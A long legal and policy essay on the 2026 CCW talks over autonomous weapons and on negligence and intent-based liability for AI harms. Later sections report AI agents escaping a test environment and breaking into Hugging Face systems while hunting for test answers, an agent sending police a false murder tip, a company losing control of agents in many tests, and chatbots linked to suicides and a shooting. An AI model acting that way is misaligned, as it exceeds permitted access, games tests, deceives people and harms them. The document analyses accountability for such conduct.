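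Some states read even the remaining text narrowly. According to the United Nations transcript of September 4, Türkiye stated for the record that "must" in the text reflects obligations a state already has, and that the references to human judgement set no standard beyond existing IHL. Türkiye also opposes using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument. On its reading, the elements would add almost nothing to the law, though they might still help officers apply it.

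### The Review Conference of November 2026

The report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from November 16. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. Løvold writes for the newsletter of Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty.

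Russia had already told a preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing arguments for more restrictions and that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control. Its statement appears in the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. China told the same meeting that it supported developing rules for emerging technologies but wanted a mandate acceptable to everyone. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and a senior diplomat told Le Poidevin in early September that the US position had hardened over the previous six months.

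*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the week. Most states initially backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the key parts of the proposal in square brackets, marking wording that not everyone accepted. A new sentence suggested that the instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and develop new rules only "where necessary".

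Those words brought the main dispute about existing law into the drafting. If the task is to codify, the drafters start from the view that the law is complete and only needs writing down. They could include the duty to anticipate a weapon's effects, but the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would seem not to belong. "Where necessary" would allow such a ban, but under the consensus rule, any state that denied it was necessary could block it, and Russia denies that it is.

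On Friday, a new proposal was first for a "framework protocol", then for a "protocol", and then for an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. Under the text at about two on Saturday morning, states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

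As Jurist reported, the expert group now has a mandate for 2027 and 2028, and at the end of that period will recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

"Elaborate" is weaker, but diplomats have used the word for treaties before. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which the Assembly adopted in 2024. The word "instrument" doesn't rule out binding law either. In 2002 the CCW's members agreed to negotiate an "instrument" on explosive remnants of war, and a year later they adopted a binding protocol, the CCW's most recent. The loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" probably matters more, because a state can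 now argue that such rules were never part of the mandate. Each step also still requires the consent of states that oppose a treaty.

### What a treaty could achieve, and the objections

A treaty's most immediate benefit would be certainty. Austria told the September meeting that without agreed rules, states would adopt a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Commanders from allied countries would also find it easier to work together if they had the same limits on how long a weapon may search for a target. Supporters also hope that a ban would stigmatize the weapons, so that even governments outside the treaty hesitate to use them, and that an early ban would stop armies from coming to rely on them.

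Certainty requires a workable definition, and the experts argued over theirs until the last evening. In den Bosch stated for the record that the definition depends on what a system can do, and that the group had not adopted proposals based on its purpose or primary function. A ship's gun with an autonomous mode would therefore count, whatever its main purpose. He also distinguished a specific group of targets, such as a formation that officers have themselves identified, from a class of targets within which the system chooses. The definition apparently covers a drone that an officer sends to find any truck of a certain model, but not one sent against a particular column of those trucks.

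The distinction is sensible, but armies could exploit it, for example by describing every vehicle in a valley as one identified group. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* points out that the experts debated for two years whether "identify" belonged in the definition, but paid little attention to what it means for a machine to select a target. A treaty can work despite some doubtful cases at the edge of its definition, but this doubt is more serious because it concerns the feature that separates autonomous weapons from other guided weapons.

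Verification is also difficult. An inspector can count mines in a warehouse, but a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software, which a manufacturer can change quickly. Inspectors would need access to code that armies guard closely, and even then they could not be sure the drones were running it. Engineers could sometimes examine a drone recovered after an attack and find software that detects people, but that would be too late to protect the victims.

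However, a treaty can work without verification. Most treaties on the conduct of war have no inspectors. When they work, it is because governments write the rules into manuals, procurement contracts and training. This constrains an army that generally tries to obey the law, but has only a weak effect on one that does not.

### The precedents of blinding lasers and landmines

The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers shows that states can ban a weapon before armies use it widely. Existing law had not settled whether using such lasers was legal. Sweden and others argued that deliberately blinding soldiers caused unnecessary suffering, while US Army lawyers had concluded in 1988 that using lasers against soldiers was lawful. By 1995 a Chinese company was offering a laser that could damage eyesight, and the US military had several laser programmes of its own. The protocol bans the use and transfer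 of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but it has no inspection system. China, Russia and the United States all eventually joined, and no army is known to have used such weapons widely since.

This precedent supports the argument for prevention and weakens the objection about verification. But the protocol required major powers to give up little. It bans only lasers designed to blind, an effect that is easy to recognise, and leaves armies free to use lasers for range-finding, guidance and disabling optical equipment, even if someone is accidentally blinded. Autonomy is a feature of many weapons, and it can keep a drone working under jamming, so a general ban on autonomous weapons would be much harder to obtain than the laser ban was. The ICRC's proposal on targeting people is closer to the laser ban because it covers a narrower use that many people find repugnant, though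 armies value the ability to attack infantry far more than they valued the ability to blind them.

The landmine ban is the better test of a treaty that major powers refuse to join. In May 1996 the CCW's members agreed by consensus on a revised protocol that still allowed anti-personnel mines if, for example, they self-destructed or were laid in marked and guarded minefields. Many governments thought this was inadequate. That October, Canada invited them to sign a complete ban within about a year. They negotiated it outside the CCW, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States stayed out after failing to get an exception for Korea, and Russia and China stayed out too. In December 1997, 122 states signed.

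More than 160 states eventually joined the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, and they have destroyed over 55 million stored mines. The stigma against mines seems to have spread to non-members too. US forces are known to have used anti-personnel mines only once in the two decades after 1997, in Afghanistan in 2002. But Russia has laid them extensively in Ukraine, and the United States agreed in 2024 to supply them to Kyiv. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland then withdrew from the treaty, citing the threat from Russia. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. The treaty changed a great deal of behaviour for a long time without the major powers, but it became fragile where members faced an armed neighbour that had never joined.

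A landmine is a crude autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, so the states still in the landmine treaty have already banned one kind of weapon that kills people without a human choosing them. But they banned mines mainly because mines keep killing civilians for years after a war, and a drone that switches itself off after an hour does not pose that danger. Campaigners need their other arguments, about surrender, proliferation and dignity, to justify extending the ban.

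Critics also fear that a weak treaty would be worse than none. If a treaty forbids unlawful weapons but doesn't require predictability and traceability, a government could argue that states considered those requirements and rejected them, and could cite the drafting record of September 2026 as support. It could add that, under the *Lotus* principle, whatever the treaty omits is allowed. The draft's Martens Clause and a statement that existing law remains in force would limit this argument, but they would not make predictability and traceability mandatory.

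The history of landmine treaties makes this risk look smaller. The 1996 protocol expressly allowed some anti-personnel mines, and most countries agreed to ban them all the following year. A disappointing text can lead governments to conclude that the forum has nothing more to offer. The danger is greater if the text convinces them that they have dealt with the problem, as a non-binding instrument in 2028 that mentions "control" easily could.

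### Routes outside the CCW

In the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, 163 states voted on October 29, 2026 for a resolution urging the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, and nine states abstained. A year earlier, 156 states voted for the equivalent resolution, which, as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots noted, called only for work "with a view to future negotiation".

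The vote overstates support for a treaty, because an "instrument" does not have to be binding. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, 70 of them among the CCW's 128 members. At the November conference, campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. A majority like that would carry a vote in the General Assembly, but the CCW requires consensus.

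The General Assembly could open negotiations itself. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, and the Assembly adopted the same text days later by 154 votes to three. Its 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons is a less encouraging example, since no nuclear-armed state has joined. The October resolution sent the matter back to the CCW instead of starting negotiations in the Assembly.

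Supporters could instead follow Canada's example and meet on their own. Either route would let them adopt the ICRC's two provisions without Russian or American consent. The United States, Russia and Israel would almost certainly stay out, and some US allies might hesitate to accept limits that did not bind American forces. The UK, for example, told the September meeting that the CCW is "uniquely suited" to the work.

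A non-binding declaration would be easier to agree on and could cover more of what armies do with AI, including targeting software like Maven, which the CCW's definition leaves out. But the United States no longer supports even modest UN work. It voted for a resolution on military AI in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025, saying the second risked leading to global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

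Governments that want a treaty must also decide whether to wait for the expert group to finish in 2028. Waiting keeps the major powers in the negotiations, but it gives armies two more years to build autonomous drones into their plans. Activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say armed drones that can strike targets independently are already deployed in a few conflict zones, but not yet widely. After the disappointing landmine protocol of 1996, Canada waited five months before it invited other states to negotiate elsewhere.

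## Negligence claims against AI developers and users

Unlike the families in Minab, a person injured by a civilian AI system can usually find a court that will hear the case, and the claim most likely to be available is negligence. Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States, where state courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. Negligence law covers any activity that creates a foreseeable risk of injury, so it can apply to a model that its developer gives away, fails to protect from theft, or uses only in-house.

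English claimants depend on negligence even more, because strict liability under the Consumer Protection Act does not cover pure software, according to the Law Gazette's report on the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (2026). The taskforce, a panel of legal experts led by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, found "no conceptual reason" why negligence could not cover AI failures, but said that no English court appeared to have applied it to one yet. The taskforce's statement is not law, but English judges have adopted its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*.

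### The four elements

A claimant has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage of a kind the law compensates. The standard of proof is a probability of more than 50%, as Lawfare explains.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to read chest scans. The developer trained the tool on images from newer scanners than the hospital's. The tool marks a scan as clear, a radiologist agrees after a quick look, and the patient dies of a cancer that went untreated for a year.

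Duty is the easiest element to establish. The hospital and the radiologist owe a duty to their patients. The developer has no contract with the patient, but since *MacPherson v. Buick* in New York in 1916 and *Donoghue v Stevenson* in Britain in 1932, manufacturers have owed a duty to strangers whom their carelessness could foreseeably injure. It is less clear whether a company that supplied the general-purpose model underlying the tool also owes the patient a duty. According to Legal IT Insider, the taskforce thinks such companies will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harms further down the supply chain.

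Breach depends on what each defendant did. The developer may have been careless in not testing the tool on older scanners, or in not warning the hospital that it was untested on them. The hospital may have been careless in not trying the tool on its own past scans before relying on it. The radiologist may have looked at the scan too quickly. A jury could find any one of them careless and the others not.

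*Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) examines the radiologist's position. Most AI at the time helped people make decisions and did not act alone. A user of such a tool can't tell which of its answers are wrong, and checking every answer from scratch would defeat its purpose. People are also bad at monitoring a system that is nearly always right. The radiologist may therefore have behaved reasonably and owe nothing. Selbst concluded that negligence law would need outside help. The problem is smaller when the patient's family can also sue the hospital that chose the tool and the company that built it, since both had time to study its error rate.

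The claim can still fail on causation after the family has proved a breach. If prompt treatment would have raised the patient's chance of survival from 10% to 40%, the patient would probably have died even with prompt treatment, and under the traditional rule the family recovers nothing for the death. English courts follow that rule, while many American states compensate for the lost chance itself. The same difficulty would arise if the radiologist had missed the tumour without using AI. The last element, damage, is met here because death and physical injury always qualify.

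### The Hand formula

The best-known test for breach comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard. Under Judge Learned Hand's test, failing to take a precaution is negligent if its burden, B, is less than the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Since most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, P has to be the amount by which the precaution would lower the probability of an accident.

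Suppose a developer is about to release a model that will help run chemical plants. Running a $2 million safety test and fixing the problems it reveals would cut the chance of a $500 million accident from 1% to 0.2%. This would reduce the expected harm by (0.01 − 0.002) × $500 million, or $4 million. That is twice the cost of the test, so skipping it is negligent.

The burden (B) includes the value of any uses lost to the fixes, as well as the developer's own spending. If the fixes also blocked uses of the model worth $3 million to customers and the public, B would rise to $5 million and the developer could lawfully omit the fixes. Ramakrishnan considers counting these lost benefits a major advantage of negligence over strict liability. A general-purpose model benefits many people who never pay its developer, so a company that had to pay for every harm might withhold useful functions.

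### When nobody can estimate the probabilities

Courts can use accident records to estimate how often a barge breaks loose, but a new model has no such record. One expert might testify that the $2 million test would have cut the risk by two percentage points, and another that it would have cut it by only a tenth of a point. The test's expected benefit would be $10 million on the first estimate and $500,000 on the second, so under the formula, skipping the test would be negligent only if the first expert is right.

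The jury only has to decide whether the reduction in the accident's probability was larger than 0.4 percentage points ($2 million divided by $500 million). For an accident that has never happened, the answer is still largely a guess.

Few juries do the calculation. Judges usually tell them to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, and lawyers argue about the developer's internal warnings, its published safety policy and the tests its rivals ran. Ignorance of a risk is no defense if the developer should have known about it. If a $50,000 test would have shown which expert was right, failing to run it may itself breach the developer's duty of care.

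The outcome of a negligence claim over AI harm is hard to predict. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, 2024), a guide for developers and policymakers, warns of unpredictable juries and of lawsuits in many states at once. Two juries could hear the same evidence about the same AI release and reach different verdicts.

Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, proposes that courts treat an AI system as negligent if it causes injuries more often than the average for everyone doing the same activity, human and machine. Courts would not need to estimate what a precaution would have achieved. Suppose human drivers cause four accidents per million miles and cover 90% of all miles, while driverless cars cause two per million and cover the rest. The combined rate is 3.8, so a driverless model with a rate of three passes the test.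 Once driverless cars cover 90% of the miles, the combined rate falls to 2.2 and the same model fails.

The standard would become stricter as the technology improved, without legislative action. It suits driving, where miles and crashes are both recorded. It is much less useful for a general-purpose model that writes code and gives medical advice, and it is no help with a disaster that happens only once.

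### Behaviour that nobody predicted

Developers may argue that they could not have foreseen what their system did. Ramakrishnan recounts that in July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a contained test environment and hacked another company's database. Perhaps no engineer could have predicted the sequence of steps it took.

Courts have long dealt with this argument by asking whether the defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), post office workers left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him. The House of Lords held the employer liable because a burn from a lamp was foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article in the *Journal of Tort Law*, argues that a new or obscure causal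 path should likewise not excuse the developer of an AI agent.

Whether a harm was foreseeable depends largely on how generally the court describes it. "Some kind of damage" is foreseeable from nearly any software, while the precise series of commands in a hacking incident almost never is. For an agent that its developer has trained to find security flaws, "unauthorised access to other companies' computers" seems about right. Judges choose between descriptions like these all the time, and each publicised incident makes the next one easier to foresee, so this difficulty does not seem to need a statute. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the UK taskforce expects that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable.

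### Proof when the system is opaque

A modern AI model consists of a vast number of numerical weights, and even its developer can't tell from them why the model produced a given output. In *Holding AI Accountable*, Lior (2024) calls this the primary challenge in debates about AI liability because it makes causation harder to prove, though she thinks tort doctrines are flexible enough to apply anyway.

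Opacity matters less for breach, which concerns people's conduct. The family in the hospital example needs to know what the developer tested, what it found and who decided to sell the tool anyway, not why the tool misread the scan. Those facts are in emails and reports, which courts can order a defendant to hand over. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge gave OpenAI a few days to provide an alleged stalker's chat logs to the lawyers of the woman suing the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

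Sometimes the accident itself is enough evidence of carelessness. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse in Liverpool onto a man in the street. He could not show what the workers had done wrong, but the court reasoned that barrels don't normally fall out of warehouses without carelessness. This doctrine is called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). A claimant who relies on it must show that such accidents don't ordinarily happen without negligence and that the defendant was responsible for the cause of this one.

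The doctrine won't help with the misread scan, since even a carefully built tool misses some tumours. It fits better when a chatbot encourages a child to commit suicide. Ramakrishnan proposes extending it into a "behavioral malfunction" doctrine. If a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it, or that plainly violates what people can expect of a safe system, the claimant could go to the jury without further proof of carelessness. He doesn't think such claimants would lose without this change, since they could probably find evidence of negligence, but the expense of finding it lowers settlements and deters some people from suing.

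This proposal's weakness is that even careful developers can't yet guarantee that their models will never behave outrageously. A model's bad act is therefore weaker evidence of carelessness than a falling barrel is. The milder version of the doctrine allows for this, because the developer can still show the jury what it did to prevent such behaviour. Adopting that version would be a modest step for a court.

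Causation is harder to prove. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, are suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's conversations with him. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported suicidal thoughts from years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The record of what ChatGPT wrote doesn't show what he would have done without it.

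English courts have relaxed the rules on proving causation where ordinary proof was impossible. Workers with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, often could not show which employer's asbestos had made them ill. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), the House of Lords let them recover damages from any employer that had wrongly increased the risk. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting of the taskforce's statement, cited mesothelioma claims to the Law Gazette to support the view that the causation gap is more theoretical than real. He may be too optimistic, because judges have kept the *Fairchild* exception narrow, and in those cases medical science had at least established that asbestos causes the disease.

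If the hospital's tool didn't save which version of the software read the scan, or what it displayed, a court can't order anyone to disclose that information later. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) propose in *Catastrophic Liability* that frontier developers document their safety work systematically, partly so that others can establish liability afterwards. A requirement to keep such records, set in advance and across an industry, should come from legislation.

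### Several companies in the chain

The patient's family may face the company that built the model, the tool's developer, a hospital and a radiologist, who all blame one another. The law professor Tschider argues that contractual limits on liability also distance the companies that create AI from the harm it does and obscure where the fault began.

Under existing English law, a hospital has a duty to its patients that it can't delegate, so it can't defend itself by blaming a fault in a tool it bought, as Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) explains. The family can sue the hospital alone. The hospital can then seek a contribution from the developer, according to Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law*.

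Many American states use joint and several liability, at least in some cases. Under this rule, if a jury awards $1 million and finds the hospital 30% at fault, the developer 50% and the model company 20%, the family can collect the full sum from the hospital, which must then seek $700,000 from the other two. In states that have abolished the rule, the family must collect each share separately and bears the loss if one defendant can't pay.

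Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has also barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still contest causation and foreseeability. A sensible court would probably have rejected the autonomy argument anyway, but the statute saves claimants from having to argue the point.

Responsibility for harm is hardest to trace when an AI agent and its user arrive at a harmful plan together. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, observes that the user may not have fully chosen the harmful course and the developer may not have specifically foreseen it. Juries can divide fault between the user and the developer, but they have few earlier cases to guide them.

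### Crimes committed with a model's help

People generally have no duty to stop a stranger from committing a crime, but they can be negligent if their own conduct makes a crime more likely, as when a shop sells a gun to someone who is openly threatening a neighbour. English law has a similar rule for a defendant who creates a "source of danger" that others misuse. The UK taskforce thought this rule could apply to AI developers, and A&O Shearman's *AI liability* lists that among the findings that may surprise some people.

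The widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI has also raised a free-speech defence, which the widow disputes, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

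OpenAI's argument about knowledge is weaker in the case of the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. The company has said it considered alerting police about the shooter's activities months earlier and decided not to, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026). Families have since sued in US federal court too, and Newsday reported that they were planning dozens of cases.

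The nearest precedent is *Tarasoff* (1976). A patient told a psychologist at a University of California clinic that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who should recognise such a danger must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. A chatbot company has no professional relationship with its users like a therapist's, and a user may never name a victim. But a company whose staff have read a user's messages and discussed calling the police knows much more than a bystander, and a court could reasonably impose a duty on those facts.

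A legislature is better suited than a jury to define a general duty to detect and report dangerous users. Suppose 100 of a company's 100 million users are planning violence. A filter that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest would produce 99 correct alerts and about 100,000 false ones. Human reviewers could remove many of the false alerts, but someone has to decide how much private conversation reviewers may read and how sure they must be before calling the police. A jury that sees only the one alert that mattered is badly placed to make those decisions. A legislature could make them for every company and protect those that comply from liability.

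### Lost money and distress

Negligence law makes it much harder to recover pure economic loss, meaning lost money that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors carelessly cut the power cable to an English factory. The owner recovered £368 for metal damaged in the furnace and £400 for the lost profit on it, but not the £1,767 it would have earned from four further melts that day, which was pure economic loss. Courts restrict such claims because one careless act can cost thousands of businesses money, and there is no obvious point at which to cut off liability.

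Much of the harm AI causes is of this kind. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer was negligent. A human salesperson would be liable for fraud, but the AI system is not a legal person and the developer did not intend to deceive anyone. The developer also does not normally owe the customer a duty to prevent financial loss, so nobody is liable. The result is the same if a model foreseeably draws a child into sexualised conversations that cause severe distress but no physical injury, because courts restrict claims for emotional harm in a similar way. Ramakrishnan calls this a "remedial black hole".

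The main exception is for careless statements that someone was entitled to rely on. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$650 in damages to Jake Moffatt, a passenger its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. This exception works well against a business that provides a chatbot to its own customers. It is less likely to help against the developer of the underlying model, a company the customer may never have heard of.

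Ramakrishnan proposes that courts recognise a duty to take care not to release an AI agent whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts if a person committed them. This would cover the fraudulent sales agent but still limit liability, since most costly mistakes are not crimes. Judges created the existing exceptions and could add this one. They are less likely to let every business that loses a day's trade when a widely used model fails recover its losses. If the public wants those losses covered, a legislature would have to decide who pays and up to what limit.

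### Industry custom as a standard of care

A developer may defend itself by showing that it tested its model as thoroughly as its competitors did. American courts treat industry custom as evidence of reasonable care but not as conclusive proof. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Most tug owners didn't supply radios, but Judge Hand held the owner liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

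The rule that courts need not defer to industry custom is especially important for AI, because a handful of companies develop the most advanced models. If all of them skipped a test to release sooner, deferring to custom would let them set their own legal standard. Custom can also count against a developer, because once one company runs a test routinely, its rivals will struggle to argue that the test was impractical.

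Courts defer more to custom in medicine, where a doctor who follows accepted practice is usually not liable. Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, considers a similar professional standard for people who build AI. Such a standard would make rulings more predictable, but accepted practice in AI changes within months and experts disagree about much of it, so it seems too early to give custom that much weight. Professional custom may eventually require the radiologist to use the tool. The UK taskforce noted that a professional could be liable for not using AI where a reasonably skilled colleague would have.

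### Where case-by-case development runs short

Courts can only develop the law if cases reach judgment. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the tort claims against Character Technologies to proceed in a suit over the suicide of a teenager who had used its chatbots (Bloomberg Law, *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide*, 2025). At that stage, the judge had to assume that the claimant's allegations were true. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle that case and four related ones in January 2026, so no jury decided whether they had been careless.

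Some 2026 rulings were procedural. In April a federal judge refused to pause or dismiss *Lyons v. OpenAI*, which concerns a man who killed his mother, while a related case went ahead in state court. Courthouse News reports that the judge found the state case might not resolve the federal one. The order did not address whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty of care. More substantial rulings may come from California, which has grouped many of the private suits against OpenAI into one coordinated proceeding. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four more suits that the lawyers expect to join it.

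Two law reform bodies are trying to help judges. The American Law Institute, a private organisation of judges, professors and lawyers whose work US courts often follow, approved a project called *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* in October 2024. The institute says it will derive the principles from existing common-law doctrines. Ramakrishnan and Mark Geistfeld, another tort scholar, are writing them. The institute scheduled a meeting on a draft for June 26, 2026, but only its members and the project's participants can read the drafts. The finished principles will not bind any court.

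The Law Commission recommends law reforms in England and Wales. Its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025) warned of cases in which "no natural or legal person is liable" for harm that an AI system causes, as quoted in PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*. The paper made no formal recommendations, but the Commission has since begun a project on product liability that will consider AI, according to Freshfields. The UK taskforce was less worried a year later, but the two bodies disagree less than they seem to, because the taskforce accepted that harm may occur even when everyone took reasonable care. In such cases, negligence law leaves the loss with the victim by design, and changing that would be a policy choice for Parliament.

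Better doctrine also cannot remove the incentive that liability gives developers to avoid testing for risks. If a company runs the $2 million test and finds a 1% risk, a future claimant can show that result to a jury, whereas skipping the test creates no such evidence. Developers are also liable for risks they should have known about, which reduces this incentive, but a claimant can't easily prove what a test would have found. Ramakrishnan finds this especially disturbing because society relies on developers to discover what their models can do. So although he defends negligence liability, he calls for regulators or neutral experts with the power to check that work before any harm occurs.

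Others would instead replace negligence with strict liability. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that courts or legislatures should do this because current law requires claimants to prove negligence. The hospital patient's family would then not have to show that the developer's testing was careless, but they would still have to show that the tool caused the death. The developer would therefore still have a reason not to keep records that might help the family.

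## AI agents and laws that turn on intent or on effects

A claimant can win a negligence case without showing that anyone meant to do harm, but other wrongs depend on what somebody knew or intended. Hacking is usually a crime only if a person gains access deliberately, and fraud requires a lie. An AI agent, a system that acts over many steps with little human direction, can now break into a computer or deceive a customer without anyone deciding that it should. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic, which sells such agents, has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

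### Wrongs that require a state of mind

The main US federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and obtains information from it. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires that a person intend to gain access and know that it is unauthorised. These requirements protect people who open the wrong file by mistake or come across a page that its owner forgot to restrict.

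Fraud has a similar limit. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the directors of an English tramway company told investors that it had the right to use steam power. That right needed the Board of Trade's consent, which the directors assumed they would get, but the Board mostly refused. The House of Lords held that a false statement is not fraud if the speaker honestly believes it, however careless the belief.

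Fault requirements vary more in defamation law. American public figures have to prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, while private individuals usually have to prove at least negligence. English claimants generally don't have to prove fault at all.

Suppose a florist asks an AI agent to find out what rival shops charge, and the agent breaks into a rival's password-protected price list. If the florist had told it to break in, the florist would be guilty, just as an adult who sends a small child to steal is guilty of the theft. But the florist only wanted some prices, and the agent's developer has never heard of the rival. Neither intended the break-in, so nobody has committed the crime, even though the agent did what a hacker does.

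In October 2026, Anthropic revealed that one of its internal agents had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder (Kahn, 2026, *Strict liability is gaining traction*). Pennsylvania's offence of false reporting requires a person to act knowingly, and Anthropic seems to have discovered the tip only when it later reviewed the agent's logs. The police never investigated the tip because it had been flagged as spam.

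### The Hugging Face intrusion

The most serious known case happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. Agents got out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. Hugging Face investigated and concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). California's attorney general says about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days.

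OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its own agents had entered Hugging Face's computers, according to a Reuters report that Porcaro cites in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026). The delay makes it hard to argue that anyone at OpenAI entered them intentionally. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher who is not a lawyer, made the same point in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, noting that the offence requires knowingly hacking a website. The federal hacking statute also lets victims sue for damages, but it expressly excludes claims for negligent software design.

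Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to calling the agents "rogue". People at OpenAI set the goals, loosened the rules and kept the tests running after warnings. Nguyen and colleagues count about nine weeks between the first sign of trouble and the shutdown. This is good evidence of carelessness but weaker evidence of intent, because someone can know that agents are misbehaving without knowing that they are inside another company's systems.

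On September 29, the public interest group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed the first suit to test the question. According to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, the suit alleges that the agents "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face, and that OpenAI employees or officers caused this with actual knowledge or "willful blindness". California's computer crime statute applies to anyone who knowingly causes unauthorized access to someone else's computer, so LASST doesn't need to show that an employee typed the commands.

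Wilful blindness is still difficult to prove. In a 2011 patent case, *Global-Tech v. SEB*, the US Supreme Court said a defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. That test would cover a manager who believed agents were very probably in outside systems and switched off the alerts to avoid finding out, but not one who read an alert and misjudged it.

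California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, mostly avoided the question of intent when he sued OpenAI on November 16. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and that its conduct is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a community shares (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, Bonta can win the deception claim by showing that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive people, even if nobody at the company meant to.

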